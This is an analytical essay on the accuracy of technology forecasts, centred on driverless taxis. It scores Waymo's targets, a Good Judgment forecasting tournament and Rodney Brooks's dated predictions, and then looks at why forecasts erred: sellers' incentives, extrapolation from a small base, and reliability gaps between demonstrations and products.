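Waymo's rides grew fivefold in the first 11 months and doubled in the next 11. Growth since March is unclear because its parent company, Alphabet, gave no weekly figure in its last two quarterly results calls. FutureSearch, a forecasting service whose machine-written reports collect such figures, estimates between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week. It notes that the fleet grew from 3,871 vehicles in June to 4,488 in November, and that weekly driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million.

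California's data are better because companies have to report their rides to the state. Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That was 50% more than a year earlier. But rides in the third quarter as a whole were 3% below the second quarter, and 47.9% of the miles had no rider, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand.

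California therefore accounts for 50% to 70% of Waymo's rides. Counting cities makes the service look more evenly spread across the country than it is, because most passengers are still in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas.

The cars' operating area also shrank on 11 November, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and a video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break. The restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its operating areas. It had already withdrawn from freeways in May over similar incidents and returned at the end of July. In between, it recalled thousands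 of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Days after the ban, Waymo issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

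Waymo says its cars crash far less than human drivers do (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Its reported collisions in California fell from 291 to 201 in the third quarter, even though the cars drove 18% more miles. The ban does not contradict Waymo's claim, because a car can be safer than people on ordinary streets and still handle a closed lane badly.

Waymo's American competitors are much smaller. Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Zoox's San Francisco service had grown by mid-2026 but was still not really open to the public. Levin reported in March that Zoox would start testing in Austin and Miami. Tesla's service is harder to classify. Levin wrote that a limited number of its cars had gone without a safety monitor, but by mid-2026 Brooks maintained that every Tesla taxi had an employee on board or following in another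 car. If Brooks is right, Tesla's taxis fail the test for a driverless service even when the driver's seat is empty. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run taxis with nobody at the wheel in parts of several large cities.

### Waymo's record on its own targets

Waymo has done well at opening cities on time. It promised Austin and Atlanta for 2025 and opened both that year. It promised five more cities for 2026, and all five had some service by 24 February and were open to anyone by 14 October. Nashville, also promised for 2026, had some service by April and opened to anyone in June. The stretch factors are 1 or less whether a city counts as open once it has some service or only once anyone can ride.

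These promises had short lead times, and Waymo could keep them with a small fleet in part of a city. Levin reports that the company's website listed 21 cities as "Up Next" in March, including New York, London and Chicago. The list gave no dates, so it cannot be scored.

Waymo is doing worse on its target for rides. In March 2026 its co-chief executive was aiming for a million paid rides a week by the end of the year. That meant doubling in about nine months, when the previous doubling had taken 11. The target's stretch factor is 0.9 so far because it is not due until 31 December. But to meet it, Waymo would need to add several hundred thousand weekly rides in under four weeks while keeping its cars off freeways.

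FutureSearch considers this highly improbable. Its median forecast for the next figure Alphabet reports, in early 2027, is 650,000. If that is right, the target was about 1.5 times the actual figure, and the forecast increase was more than three times the actual increase. If rides then grow by 5% a month, roughly the rate between April 2025 and February 2026, they would reach a million in the autumn of 2027, for a stretch factor of about 2. The company has the best data on driverless cars and was forecasting its own operations nine months ahead, yet it seems to have assumed that a good year's growth would continue.

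### Why the first decade was slow

In 2019 Waymo's service in Chandler had about 1,500 monthly users and gave about 100,000 rides in total, fewer than the current fleet gives in two days. The cars did not run in the rain, and a remote person monitored every ride. Brooks argued at the time that this was not yet a driverless taxi service, even in a fairly small city.

Unusual situations were the hardest part of self-driving. In November 2025 a Waymo on a steep San Francisco street tried to squeeze past a delivery truck parked outside Brooks's house, although a nine-foot load stuck out from the truck's side. Brooks walked towards the car until it backed up. It tried twice more before turning around, probably after a remote worker told it where to go. A human driver would have understood the scene at once. Engineers can fix one such case, but there are thousands of others, and a test fleet may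 go months without encountering a particular one.

Proving that a car is safe takes even longer. About 1.3 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no deadlier, a company would need to drive roughly 240 million miles without a death (three divided by the death rate, a standard statistical rule). Ford planned to have about 30 test cars by the end of 2016, and they would need more than 200 years to cover that distance if each drove 100 miles every day. Waymo's current fleet covers it in 40 weeks.

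Companies do not have to prove this before they launch, because they can use simulations and count less serious crashes, which are much more common. But the arithmetic shows why promises were hard to keep in five years with 30 cars. Emerj reports that in 2019 Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, postponed its driverless service in San Francisco beyond the end of the year. Its chief executive said it needed many more testing and validation miles.

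Money ran short as the promised dates slipped. Daimler's "reality check" also questioned how much the company would ever earn from self-driving cars. All three companies that deployed driverless taxis in the United States had very large owners, but Cruise still failed.

### Cruise, and the growth after 2023

Cruise was the first to run a regular robotaxi service in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco, with an app that anyone could download. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged them along the street. Cruise was not fully open about what happened. General Motors suspended the service that autumn and closed the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise had also admitted that staff intervened a few percent of the time.

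The growth since then is therefore almost entirely Waymo's. The loss of its main competitor probably helped it in San Francisco, but it does not explain the growth in cities where Cruise had barely started. Several other things changed:

- Waymo had a system that worked in one difficult city, so it could copy much of it to the next. It went from three cities at the start of 2025 to at least 13 less than two years later.
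- It raised $5.6 billion for expansion, and its fleet tripled between May 2025 and November 2026.
- In Austin and Atlanta it offered rides through Uber's app, which gave it customers from the first day.
- It chose cities where snow is rare. None of the ten it had opened or announced by January 2026 regularly gets much of it.

Waymo also promised less than the carmakers had. Nissan said in 2013 that its cars would drive in cities without the detailed 3D maps that Google's cars needed. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, kept to defined areas and kept people available to help. According to Brooks, these people are customer-support agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who advise the cars, and gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

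California's figures show that remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, about once every 200 miles. This is much rarer than the "every few miles" that Brooks believed, though the count may leave out questions that staff answered while a car was still moving. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the cars did not become more independent over those six months.

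At that rate, 6 million miles a week would produce about 175 stops an hour nationwide. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at the start of 2026, so each would handle two or three stops an hour. The million trips a day that Waymo imagined in 2018 would need about 1,000 remote staff on duty if miles grew in proportion to rides. That is far fewer people than the drivers the service would replace, but it leaves out the gig workers and the people who clean and charge the cars.

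## Scoring probability forecasts and sceptics on self-driving cars

The executives who promised driverless cars by 2020 had cars, shares or a taxi service to sell. Other people with much less to gain made forecasts about the same technology in the same years. Some gave probabilities, and Rodney Brooks gave dates, so we can check whether they did better than the executives.

### The Wharton and Good Judgment tournament

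In the Wharton and Good Judgment tournament of 2017 to 2018, nearly 1,600 forecasters made almost 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions about the car industry, eight of them about autonomous vehicles. Kapoor and colleagues tracked how the crowd's combined probability for each answer changed over time.

| Question | Crowd's early view | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will Uber settle, or lose, Waymo's trade-secrets case before July 2018? | 75% yes | Yes |
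| How many copies of Baidu's open driving software will developers have made by 30 March 2018? | Split between under 1,750 and up to 3,000 | 2,001 to 3,000 |
| Will Waymo launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018? | 75% yes | Yes, according to the organisers |
| Will General Motors test an autonomous car in New York City before April 2018? | 70% yes | No |
| Will the US president sign a law exempting more autonomous cars from safety standards before 2018? | 30% yes | No |
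| Will Audi sell a car with Traffic Jam Pilot, a Level 3 system, before 20 July 2018? | Near 0% | No |
| How many companies will hold California permits for testing without a driver on 1 July 2018? | 70% for one to three | None |
| How many accidents with autonomous cars will California receive reports of in the first half of 2018? | Up to 90% for fewer than 10 | 26 |

The organisers count three of the eight outcomes as progress and five as evidence against it. The crowd began optimistic on six questions and became more pessimistic on five of them before the deadline.

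Even three out of eight is generous, because one of the three was a legal settlement and another measured developers' interest in some software. Only the Waymo question was about cars carrying passengers, and the organisers' answer to it is doubtful.

Some of the early optimism seems to have come from the companies. The crowd gave General Motors a 70% chance of testing in New York just after the company announced that it would. The same thing happened on a question about electric cars. Tesla had set a goal of delivering 100,000 to 200,000 Model 3s in the second half of 2017, and the crowd at first put nearly 90% on a total between 50,000 and 200,000 by July 2018. Tesla delivered about 28,000. The forecasters revised their estimates within months, once they saw how few cars Tesla was making. Such revisions are easier for anonymous forecasters than for executives, who have to explain them to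 investors.

The best forecasters did much better than the rest. Across all 17 questions, the top ten had Brier scores between 0.13 and 0.36, while the median scores on the questions they answered were between 0.34 and 0.43. Good Judgment adds up the squared errors over all the possible answers, so its scores run from 0 to 2, lower scores are better, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Because the top ten were picked afterwards from 1,600 forecasters, some of their scores will have been lucky, but three of them had also finished in the top ten of a similar tournament in 2016, which would be very unlikely by luck alone.

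### Did Waymo launch a driverless service in March 2018?

The Waymo question opened in November 2017, shortly after the company announced that it was testing cars in Arizona with nobody at the wheel and planned to launch a service. The crowd's forecast fell from 75% to about 40% by early December, recovered briefly, and then sank to 15%, where it remained when the organisers closed the question as a Yes on 13 March 2018.

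Few individual forecasters thought the probability was 15%. Kapoor and colleagues report that almost everyone was more than 80% sure of the answer, with more people sure of No than of Yes. The optimists cited Waymo's permit and the press coverage of its Arizona trials, while the pessimists cited legal liability and public mistrust.

The wording of the question suggested a service that anyone could use, but under its rules a service limited to members of Waymo's Early Rider Program, whom the company approved in advance, would count. A Waymo employee could also be in the car, as long as they were not in the driver's seat.

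The answer therefore depends on whether early riders had a human in the driver's seat. The organisers cite two news stories, from Fortune and TechCrunch, to support their Yes. But Brooks (2020) reproduces a note from 1 January 2019, almost ten months later, that every announced service still had human safety drivers on board. Brooks dates Waymo's taxi service without safety drivers to 2019. It was open to a few hundred approved riders at first, and to the general public only from October 2020.

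The Yes answer is defensible only if a few trial rides with an empty driver's seat count as launching a service. In the ordinary sense of the words, the answer was No, and the service the question described opened more than two years after the deadline.

The crowd's score depends heavily on which of the two answers is used. On the 0-to-1 scale, its final forecast of 15% scores 0.72 if the answer was Yes, which is very poor, and 0.02 if it was No. Its move from 75% to 15% was a serious mistake in the first case and a good correction in the second. For the five yes-or-no questions in the table, the early forecasts average 0.14 if Waymo launched its service in time and 0.24 if it did not. The second figure is barely better than the 0.25 that answering 50% to every question would score.

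### Brooks's "no earlier than" dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks (2018) published predictions about cars, robots and space travel, with dates attached, to temper what he saw as hype. Eighteen were about cars. He was not selling driverless cars, but he was not entirely impartial, since he has founded several robot companies. In July 2026 he contrasted Waymo's use of remote staff with the warehouse robots of his current company, Robust AI, which work without them.

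Brooks dated his predictions in three ways. BY 2031 means that something will happen by then. NIML, "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. Most of his car predictions use the third, NET, which means "no earlier than". A prediction of "no earlier than 2022" is wrong only if the event happens before 2022, so it is right even if the event never happens. Naming an earlier year therefore makes such a forecast safer.

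In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one commenter pointed out that Brooks's forecast of "flying cars no earlier than 2025" would still be correct if they arrived in 2060. Another defended Brooks because executives were promising much earlier dates at the time. Both are right. "No earlier than 2022" was a bold reply to "driverless cars by 2020", but it gave little indication of when the cars would arrive.

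A stricter test is to treat each year as the date Brooks expected the event and calculate a stretch factor. The table does this for seven predictions, counting from 1 January 2018 to the start of the year named. Events that have not happened are scored as of 5 December 2026.

| Event | No earlier than | What happened | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Not yet | At least 3.0 |
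| Such a lane where the cars communicate and drive close together | 2024 | Not yet | At least 1.5 |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2022 | October 2020, 2023 or not yet, depending on the reading | 0.7, about 1.4 or at least 2.2 |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | February to October 2026, on looser readings | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Perhaps 1.7 to 1.9 |
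| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 13 cities open to anyone by October 2026 | Not due |
| Driverless taxis with a free choice of stops in one major US city | 2032 | By the end of 2024, on a loose reading | 0.5 |

Brooks's ten-city forecast is the most impressive. In January 2018, when Waymo had only just begun sending empty cars onto public roads, he predicted that service would reach ten cities in 2025 or later. Service in the tenth city began in 2026.

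Brooks was too optimistic about the reserved lane. He expected it to be the quickest way to get driverless cars onto freeways safely, and a consortium had worked on the idea in the 1990s. But the companies wanted cars that needed no help from the road, and nobody built the lanes. Brooks first marked the forecast "technically correct". A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), he changed the grade to too optimistic and asked whether he deserved any credit for predicting that something would not happen soon when nobody was working on it.

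Brooks's forecast that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027 is still correct, but within a few years it had seemed both too pessimistic and too optimistic. Electric cars were 1.7% of US sales in 2020, yet a critic cited the forecast as proof that Brooks was a pessimist. By the end of 2023 their share had reached 8.1%, and 30% by 2027 no longer looked absurd. Sales then stalled, and the share for 2025 was still under 8.5%, even though buyers rushed to beat the end of a tax credit that autumn. Brooks (2025) estimated that the share was doubling every four to five years and needed two more doublings, which would put 30% between 2033 and 2035.

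The forecast for the first taxi service is harder to grade. If the Phoenix area counts as a major city, Brooks's forecast of "no earlier than 2022" was wrong, because Waymo opened to the public there in October 2020. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, refused to count that service because it was in the suburb of Chandler, the cars had remote overseers, and Waymo was aiming for only about 100 rides a week. The objection to Chandler is reasonable, since the 2018 wording required a major city. On that reading, the relevant case is San Francisco in 2023, a year after Brooks's date. Scorecards since 2022 have printed the forecast as "no earlier than 2021", although Brooks says he has never changed the original columns. The slip does not affect the grade, because no such service opened to the public in 2021.

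### The forecast for 2032

Brooks's original table predicted that a driverless taxi service with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations" would arrive in a major US city no earlier than 2032, and added that Uber and Lyft could already do this with human drivers. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He put the forecast under "hemming and hawing" rather than grading it as wrong, because humans still help the cars and passengers have less choice of pickup and drop-off points than with a human driver.

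Many readers thought Brooks was changing the test. One commenter in the 2025 discussion suggested that even if Waymo needed help only once every 1,000 miles, Brooks could multiply that by all the miles Americans drive and announce billions of interventions. In the following year's thread, calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, another commenter accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and noted that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. A third replied that the companies were the ones rules lawyering, because a disengagement means a return to manual control and so excludes remote advice.

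The reply is correct about the 10,000 miles. But Brooks reported in 2025 that cars received remote help once every one to two miles, which is hard to reconcile with California's later figure of about once every 200 miles.

Brooks made his test for driverless services stricter over time. His 2018 post does not mention remote staff in connection with this forecast. In January 2019 he wrote that a driverless service must have no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". No company had yet removed its safety drivers from a taxi service, so he did not add this condition to avoid admitting a mistake. By 2021 he was also asking companies whether remote staff could stop a car or choose a point for it to drive to. This was stricter than his 2019 test, because staff who advise a car are not operating it.

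In July 2026 he relaxed it again for the forecast about 50 cities. He now accepts services where remote staff can intervene because, he said, the world had changed "out from under me". If remote help is acceptable in 50 cities, it probably should not disqualify the service in San Francisco.

Brooks has two better arguments in his original text. The first is that the service must offer arbitrary drop-off locations, which it does not if it cannot reliably take passengers to their door. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, which Brooks published in August 2026, describes a ride home that ended somewhere other than his house, after more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. An Uber driver would have taken him to his door. The second is that the milestones in his 2018 post are about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations. Waymo had annual revenue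 of about $350 million at the start of 2026, but that does not show whether it makes a profit.

On a strict reading, the forecast still stands, but it has more than five years to run, and Waymo would only have to improve its drop-offs and make a profit to prove it wrong. On a loose reading, it failed in 2024, halfway through the time Brooks allowed. The loose reading is closer to how most passengers would describe the service.

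Several critics wanted an independent platform such as Metaculus or Polymarket to judge Brooks's forecasts, so that he would not be grading his own work. But the Waymo question in the Good Judgment tournament had independent judges and written rules, and its answer is at least as doubtful as any of Brooks's grades. It matters more that the rules for judging a forecast cover what people will later want to know, which is hard to ensure before anyone has seen the product.

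### How much better the outsiders did

Forecasters with no cars to sell could still be too optimistic. Paul Christiano, for example, lost his bet that ten cities would have driverless taxis by July 2023. Brooks, who had worked in AI and robotics for about four decades, predicted that this would happen no earlier than 2025, which was closer to the outcome.

Like the executives, the tournament crowd was too optimistic, but its error was smaller and it soon corrected it. Its three clear early misses, on the New York tests, the California permits and the accident reports, were all too optimistic. If misses were equally likely in either direction, all three would be optimistic one time in eight. Adding the Waymo question, on the strict reading, makes it four out of four, which would happen one time in sixteen. This is suggestive at best, and the questions were not independent, because they covered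 one industry in one year and the same news affected several of them. They also closed within a year, so they are weak evidence about forecasts made five or ten years ahead.

By Brooks's count, nine of his 18 car forecasts are settled, and in none of them did the event happen before the year he named. This is weak evidence of skill, because someone who had answered "never" to all nine would have done just as well on Brooks's own strict readings. He does not accept that a truly driverless taxi service exists. One critic joked that a rock with "nothing in AI ever works" written on it could replace the scorecard. On looser readings, "never" is wrong about both the first taxi service and the ten cities, while Brooks is wrong about the first service at most. He therefore looks more skilful if Waymo counts as driverless, which he disputes.

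These records suggest that people with less to sell were less wrong about the next few years, mostly because they expected delays or revised their numbers sooner. They do not show how long after a company's date an event will happen, or that the most sceptical forecaster is the safest guide. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described the sceptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. But the company in trouble was Cruise, and by the end of that year Waymo was running the San Francisco service that Brooks had not expected until 2032.

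## Finding the systematic errors and their causes

The simplest way to look for causes of forecast errors is to sort the scored forecasts by something already known when the speaker made them, such as whether the speaker sold the product, and compare the groups. The groups here contain one to six speakers each, and those speakers seldom forecast the same event, so the comparison can suggest a cause or cast doubt on one but cannot prove one.

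### Sorting the scores

| Sorted by | Group | Scores | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake: car dates with lead times of 3 to 7 years | Sellers | Stretch factors of at least 1.7 to 3.1 | 5 |
| | Others | Stretch factors from 1.2 to 2.0 or more | 3 |
| Stake: device totals that include phones | Network-equipment makers | Yearly growth 4% to 9% too high | 2 |
| | Research firms | Yearly growth 8% to 10% too high | 2 |
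| Type | Targets | From on time to abandoned | 3 |
| | Dated visions | 2.3 times the actual number | 1 |
| Stage | Driverless taxis available in ten cities | Stretch factors of 1.2 to 1.45 | 2 |
| | Large-scale use | One of six met, on a loose reading | 6 |
| Lead time: device totals, 4 to 11 years ahead | All | Yearly growth 4% to 15% too high | 6 |

The dates forecast by companies selling self-driving cars look less accurate than other people's, but the companies also predicted more than Paul Christiano and Rodney Brooks, whose forecasts required only some self-driving service in ten cities. Anthony Foxx, the US transportation secretary, had nothing to sell, but his forecast was about as ambitious as the companies' and scored about as badly. For the total number of connected devices, equipment makers' forecasts were no further off than research firms'.

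The effect of a prediction's type (forecast, target or vision) is hard to separate from the effect of its source's stake in the outcome, because all the targets came from companies or governments with something to promote. Ericsson's "vision" of 50 billion connections was too high by the same factor as Cisco's forecast of 50 billion devices, so in that case calling it a vision made no difference to accuracy.

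The stage being forecast seems to matter most for accuracy. Five of the six forecasts of large-scale use have not come true, and the sixth, about connected devices in homes, came true only if almost any gadget counts as a connected device.

Errors in forecasts of device totals accumulated at a similar yearly rate over short and long periods, so longer forecasts ended up further off. Forecasts of dates are harder to compare by lead time. If two promises were made on the same day and neither has been met, the one with the shorter deadline always scores worse, even if both speakers were equally wrong.

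### Speakers who gain from being believed

Sellers gain from naming early dates, and research firms have a similar but weaker incentive to be optimistic. Peter Middleton of Gartner told IEEE Spectrum that the firm's projections help companies decide whether to enter a market and venture capitalists decide where to invest. Vernon Turner of IDC thought it more practical to treat the estimates as a signal than to focus on specific numbers. Clients who only want to know whether a market will be large may not mind a forecast that is double the actual number.

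Sincere belief could produce the same pattern, because people who expect a technology to succeed are more likely to go and work on it. Ford funded self-driving software for years, which suggests that its managers believed at least some of what they announced. It is hard to tell from outside whether a forecast comes from belief or incentive, but both make the predicted date too early.

There is little sign that inside knowledge makes forecasts more accurate. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific field.

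Sellers' optimism also spreads to people with nothing to sell. For example, the crowd in the forecasting tournament believed General Motors' plan to test in New York. This may be why sorting forecasts by the forecaster's stake shows only a modest difference.

### Growth rates carried on from a small base

A product that gains one million users every year grows by 100% in its second year and 10% in its eleventh. A forecaster who sees the first doubling and assumes users will keep doubling every year predicts 1,024 million users in year eleven instead of 11 million. Milder versions of this error appear throughout the record of past forecasts. Cisco, for example, assumed 15% annual growth when the actual rate was about 6%.

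A straight line that starts at 7 billion connected devices in 2018 and adds 2 billion a year comes within a billion of IoT Analytics' counts for 2019, 2020 and 2021. It gives 21 billion for 2025, when the firm counted 21.1 billion. The firm had instead raised its forecast after a strong 2019.

A wrong starting figure is a rival explanation for Cisco's error, but not for IoT Analytics', because that firm used its own count.

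Extending a trend is generally a reasonable method. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found that 48% of forecasts based on measured trends came true on time, compared with 16% of forecasts from expert panels. The trends worth extending seem to be long ones, and two good years of sales are not enough to establish one. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, recommends looking for sustained trends in which capabilities rise and costs fall, since lower costs let more people contribute and keep the trend going.

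### Demonstrations mistaken for products

Suppose a taxi service provides 500,000 driverless trips a week, about as many as Waymo does now, and a trip fails if the car gets stuck, blocks a road or drops the passenger in the wrong place. The table shows how many of these trips fail at each success rate. The third column shows how many trips in a row must succeed for a company to be 95% confident that it has reached that rate. The last column shows how long that would take ten test cars making 20 trips a day each.

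| Trips that succeed | Failures per week | Perfect trips needed as proof | Time for ten test cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50,000 | 30 | A few hours |
| 99% | 5,000 | 300 | 1.5 days |
| 99.9% | 500 | 3,000 | 15 days |
| 99.99% | 50 | 30,000 | 5 months |
| 99.999% | 5 | 300,000 | 4 years |

People watching a demonstration cannot tell most of these rows apart. A car that succeeds on 99% of trips will complete ten consecutive trips about 90% of the time, and one that succeeds on 99.999% will almost always do so, although the first car fails a thousand times as often.

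Each row can take as much work to reach as the one before. A car might have ten faults that each spoil one trip in 100, ten more that each spoil one in 1,000, and ten more that each spoil one in 10,000. Fixing the first ten raises the success rate from about 89% to 99%. Fixing the next ten takes similar engineering work but raises the rate by only one percentage point, and fixing the last ten adds a tenth of a point. The engineers must also drive ten times as far to encounter each fault in the next group. In practice, the rare faults are probably more numerous, so later steps may take more work.

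This makes progress easy to misjudge. A company that takes two years to get from 90% to 99% appears to have almost finished, but if it needs 99.999% and each additional nine also takes two years, it has three nines and six years to go.

Some faults also stay hidden until engineers have fixed others. A 2023 post on the blog amistrongeryet argues that a car has to stay in its lane before its makers can learn about windblown rubbish, and cope with rubbish before it covers enough miles to meet emergency crews. The post adds that, as far as its writer knows, nobody foresaw people disabling the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. One Cruise car drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete.

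#### How people make up for missing reliability

Companies can launch before the software reaches the reliability in the table's bottom row if people deal with the failures. In California, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars at least 3.5 times for every 100 rides in the third quarter of 2026. This minimum assumes that every month matched the record number of rides that Hubbard reports for September. Some of those cars had no passenger, and many of the stops were probably brief. Even so, the software may be closer to the top of the table than the bottom when judged by how often it works without help, while passengers experience a much more reliable service.

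The success rate a product needs therefore depends on how serious its failures are. If a gig worker can fix a stuck car for $20, 500 failures a week cost $10,000, which is trivial for a service of that size. A robot vacuum stuck under a sofa takes its owner a minute to free. But Waymo lost access to California's freeways because its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, and a remote adviser can't undo a collision.

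Low expected profits could instead explain the gap between demonstration and product, since Daimler doubted that self-driving cars would ever earn much. This explanation overlaps with reliability, because companies must pay for each improvement in reliability before the service earns anything. Cruise's record suggests that reliability mattered in its own right. Cruise had a wealthy owner and launched early, but it lost its service after one badly handled crash.

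### Dates that move with the calendar

Some forecasters keep predicting that an event is about the same number of years away. One measure of this is the number of years the predicted date moved divided by the number of years between the forecasts. A result of 0 means the date didn't change, and 1 means the event came no closer. Elon Musk's predicted dates for self-driving cars moved by eight years in the nine years after October 2016, a result of about 0.9.

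Hidden problems would produce this pattern. If a forecaster estimates only how long the known problems will take to fix, and fixing them always reveals about as many new ones, the estimate stays at "about a year".

A forecaster can also keep moving a date back honestly. If an event has a 20% chance of happening each year, however long people have already waited, the average wait is five years today and will still be five years in three years' time if it hasn't happened by then. But this doesn't justify repeatedly predicting that the event is about a year away. If the average wait really had been one year, nine years would pass without the event in only about one in 8,000 cases, so the forecaster should have lengthened the estimate well before the ninth year.

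### Definitions that change until the forecast seems met

When a product falls short of the original promise, people often keep the name and lower the requirement, as they did with self-driving cars. Brooks expects the same to happen with "humanoid robots". He predicts that they will have wheels instead of legs, and many will have two-fingered grippers instead of hands, but companies will still call them humanoid.

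The same forecasts can score differently depending on the test. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and asked ten senior US Army scientists to rate them. The average rating was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is entirely true, and 81% of the statements were rated at least half true. When Kott and Perconti instead counted the statements that had pointed to a research direction still considered promising, the share rose to 89%.

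People who grade their own predictions have an obvious reason to choose a generous test. Andy Hinesight reports accuracy rates of about 67% for its author, a futurist, and his colleagues, and 78% for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who also assessed his own predictions. When an outside panel judged another well-known set of predictions, fewer than half passed, though some of the gap may be due to differences in how difficult the predictions were.

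Changing a definition is sometimes an improvement. In 2012, for example, nobody knew what kind of driverless car people would find useful. A change can also hurt the forecaster, as when later writers applied the forecast of 50 billion devices to the Internet of Things alone.

### Missing standards, rules and repair staff

A product that works may still need a common standard, a permit, insurance, repair crews and customers who want it. If each of these five has an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five will be is only 33%. A forecaster who considers them one at a time will find each one likely and may overlook how unlikely it is that all five will be ready.

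The shared standard for smart home products, for example, came too late to help the forecasts for 2022 come true. Driverless taxis needed help that the promises of 2016 did not mention, including from police officers and firefighters who know how to deal with a car with no driver. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 first responders.

Forecasters most easily forget customers. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000, including automated grocery and department stores. According to *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998), such stores were technically feasible more than thirty years later but unwanted. Wise also found that Americans' predictions between 1890 and 1940 were significantly less accurate about the effects of technology than about the technology itself.

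Technology was the main obstacle to self-driving cars around 2018. Carmakers still lacked the federal law they wanted by the middle of that year, but this didn't stop Waymo from running cars in Arizona with nobody at the wheel. Missing rules and staff probably mattered more afterwards. For homes and factories, McKinsey's findings on slow adoption suggest something closer to the reverse, with the surrounding conditions holding back adoption first and the technology mattering more later.

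### Growth underestimated once a product works

Forecasters have also underestimated progress. On a loose reading of Brooks's forecast, Waymo's San Francisco service arrived about eight years early. In January 2026 he expected Waymo to reach ten cities that year, and by September Compton counted 14, though the company was still admitting riders gradually in some of them. Brooks admits that a larger surprise, outside his predictions, was the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from 46 in total by the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later.

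The figures in the reliability table may explain why growth can speed up so suddenly. A fleet of ten cars needs four years to complete 300,000 trips, while a fleet that completes 500,000 trips a week needs about four days. Once a service is good enough to launch, it encounters rare faults much faster, and each fix improves every car. The company can also expand to new cities without repeating most of the work. Forecasters who remember the slow years may expect slow growth to continue.

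*The manifold problems of technology forecasting* agrees that technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic, but notes that the success of mobile phones surprised even some of their promoters, and that people had underestimated computers before that. Kay argues that someone who projected past trends forward in 1966 would have expected too much change in materials, transport and medicine, and too little change only in electronics.

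Survivorship bias makes this error look more common than it is. People remember Falcon 9 and Waymo because they kept growing, but Cruise also had a working service and it closed. Forecasts of growth after launch can also be too high. Waymo now looks likely to fall well short of its target of a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, and smart speakers worked from the start but never reached the share of homes that analysts expected.

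### How well people have forecast other technologies

Several researchers have scored large sets of technology forecasts, using different tests.

| Study | Forecasts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Americans' predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to being so | Less than half |
| Albright | 100 innovations listed in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of "okay" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
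| Fye and colleagues | About 310 technology forecasts | Event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead | Same as Fye and colleagues, or within the range the forecaster gave | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 2020 | Proven in tests, on sale or in trial use anywhere | Average rating 0.76 |

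*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which Mullins co-wrote, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the lead time affected accuracy. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Mullins had meanwhile extended the work to 1,055 forecasts, and six of the eight methods beat a random guess. The 2018 study covered only forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and included economics and population as well as technology.

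Under their 30% rule, a forecast passes if its stretch factor is between 0.7 and 1.3. Brooks's date for ten cities passes, but Christiano's narrowly fails.

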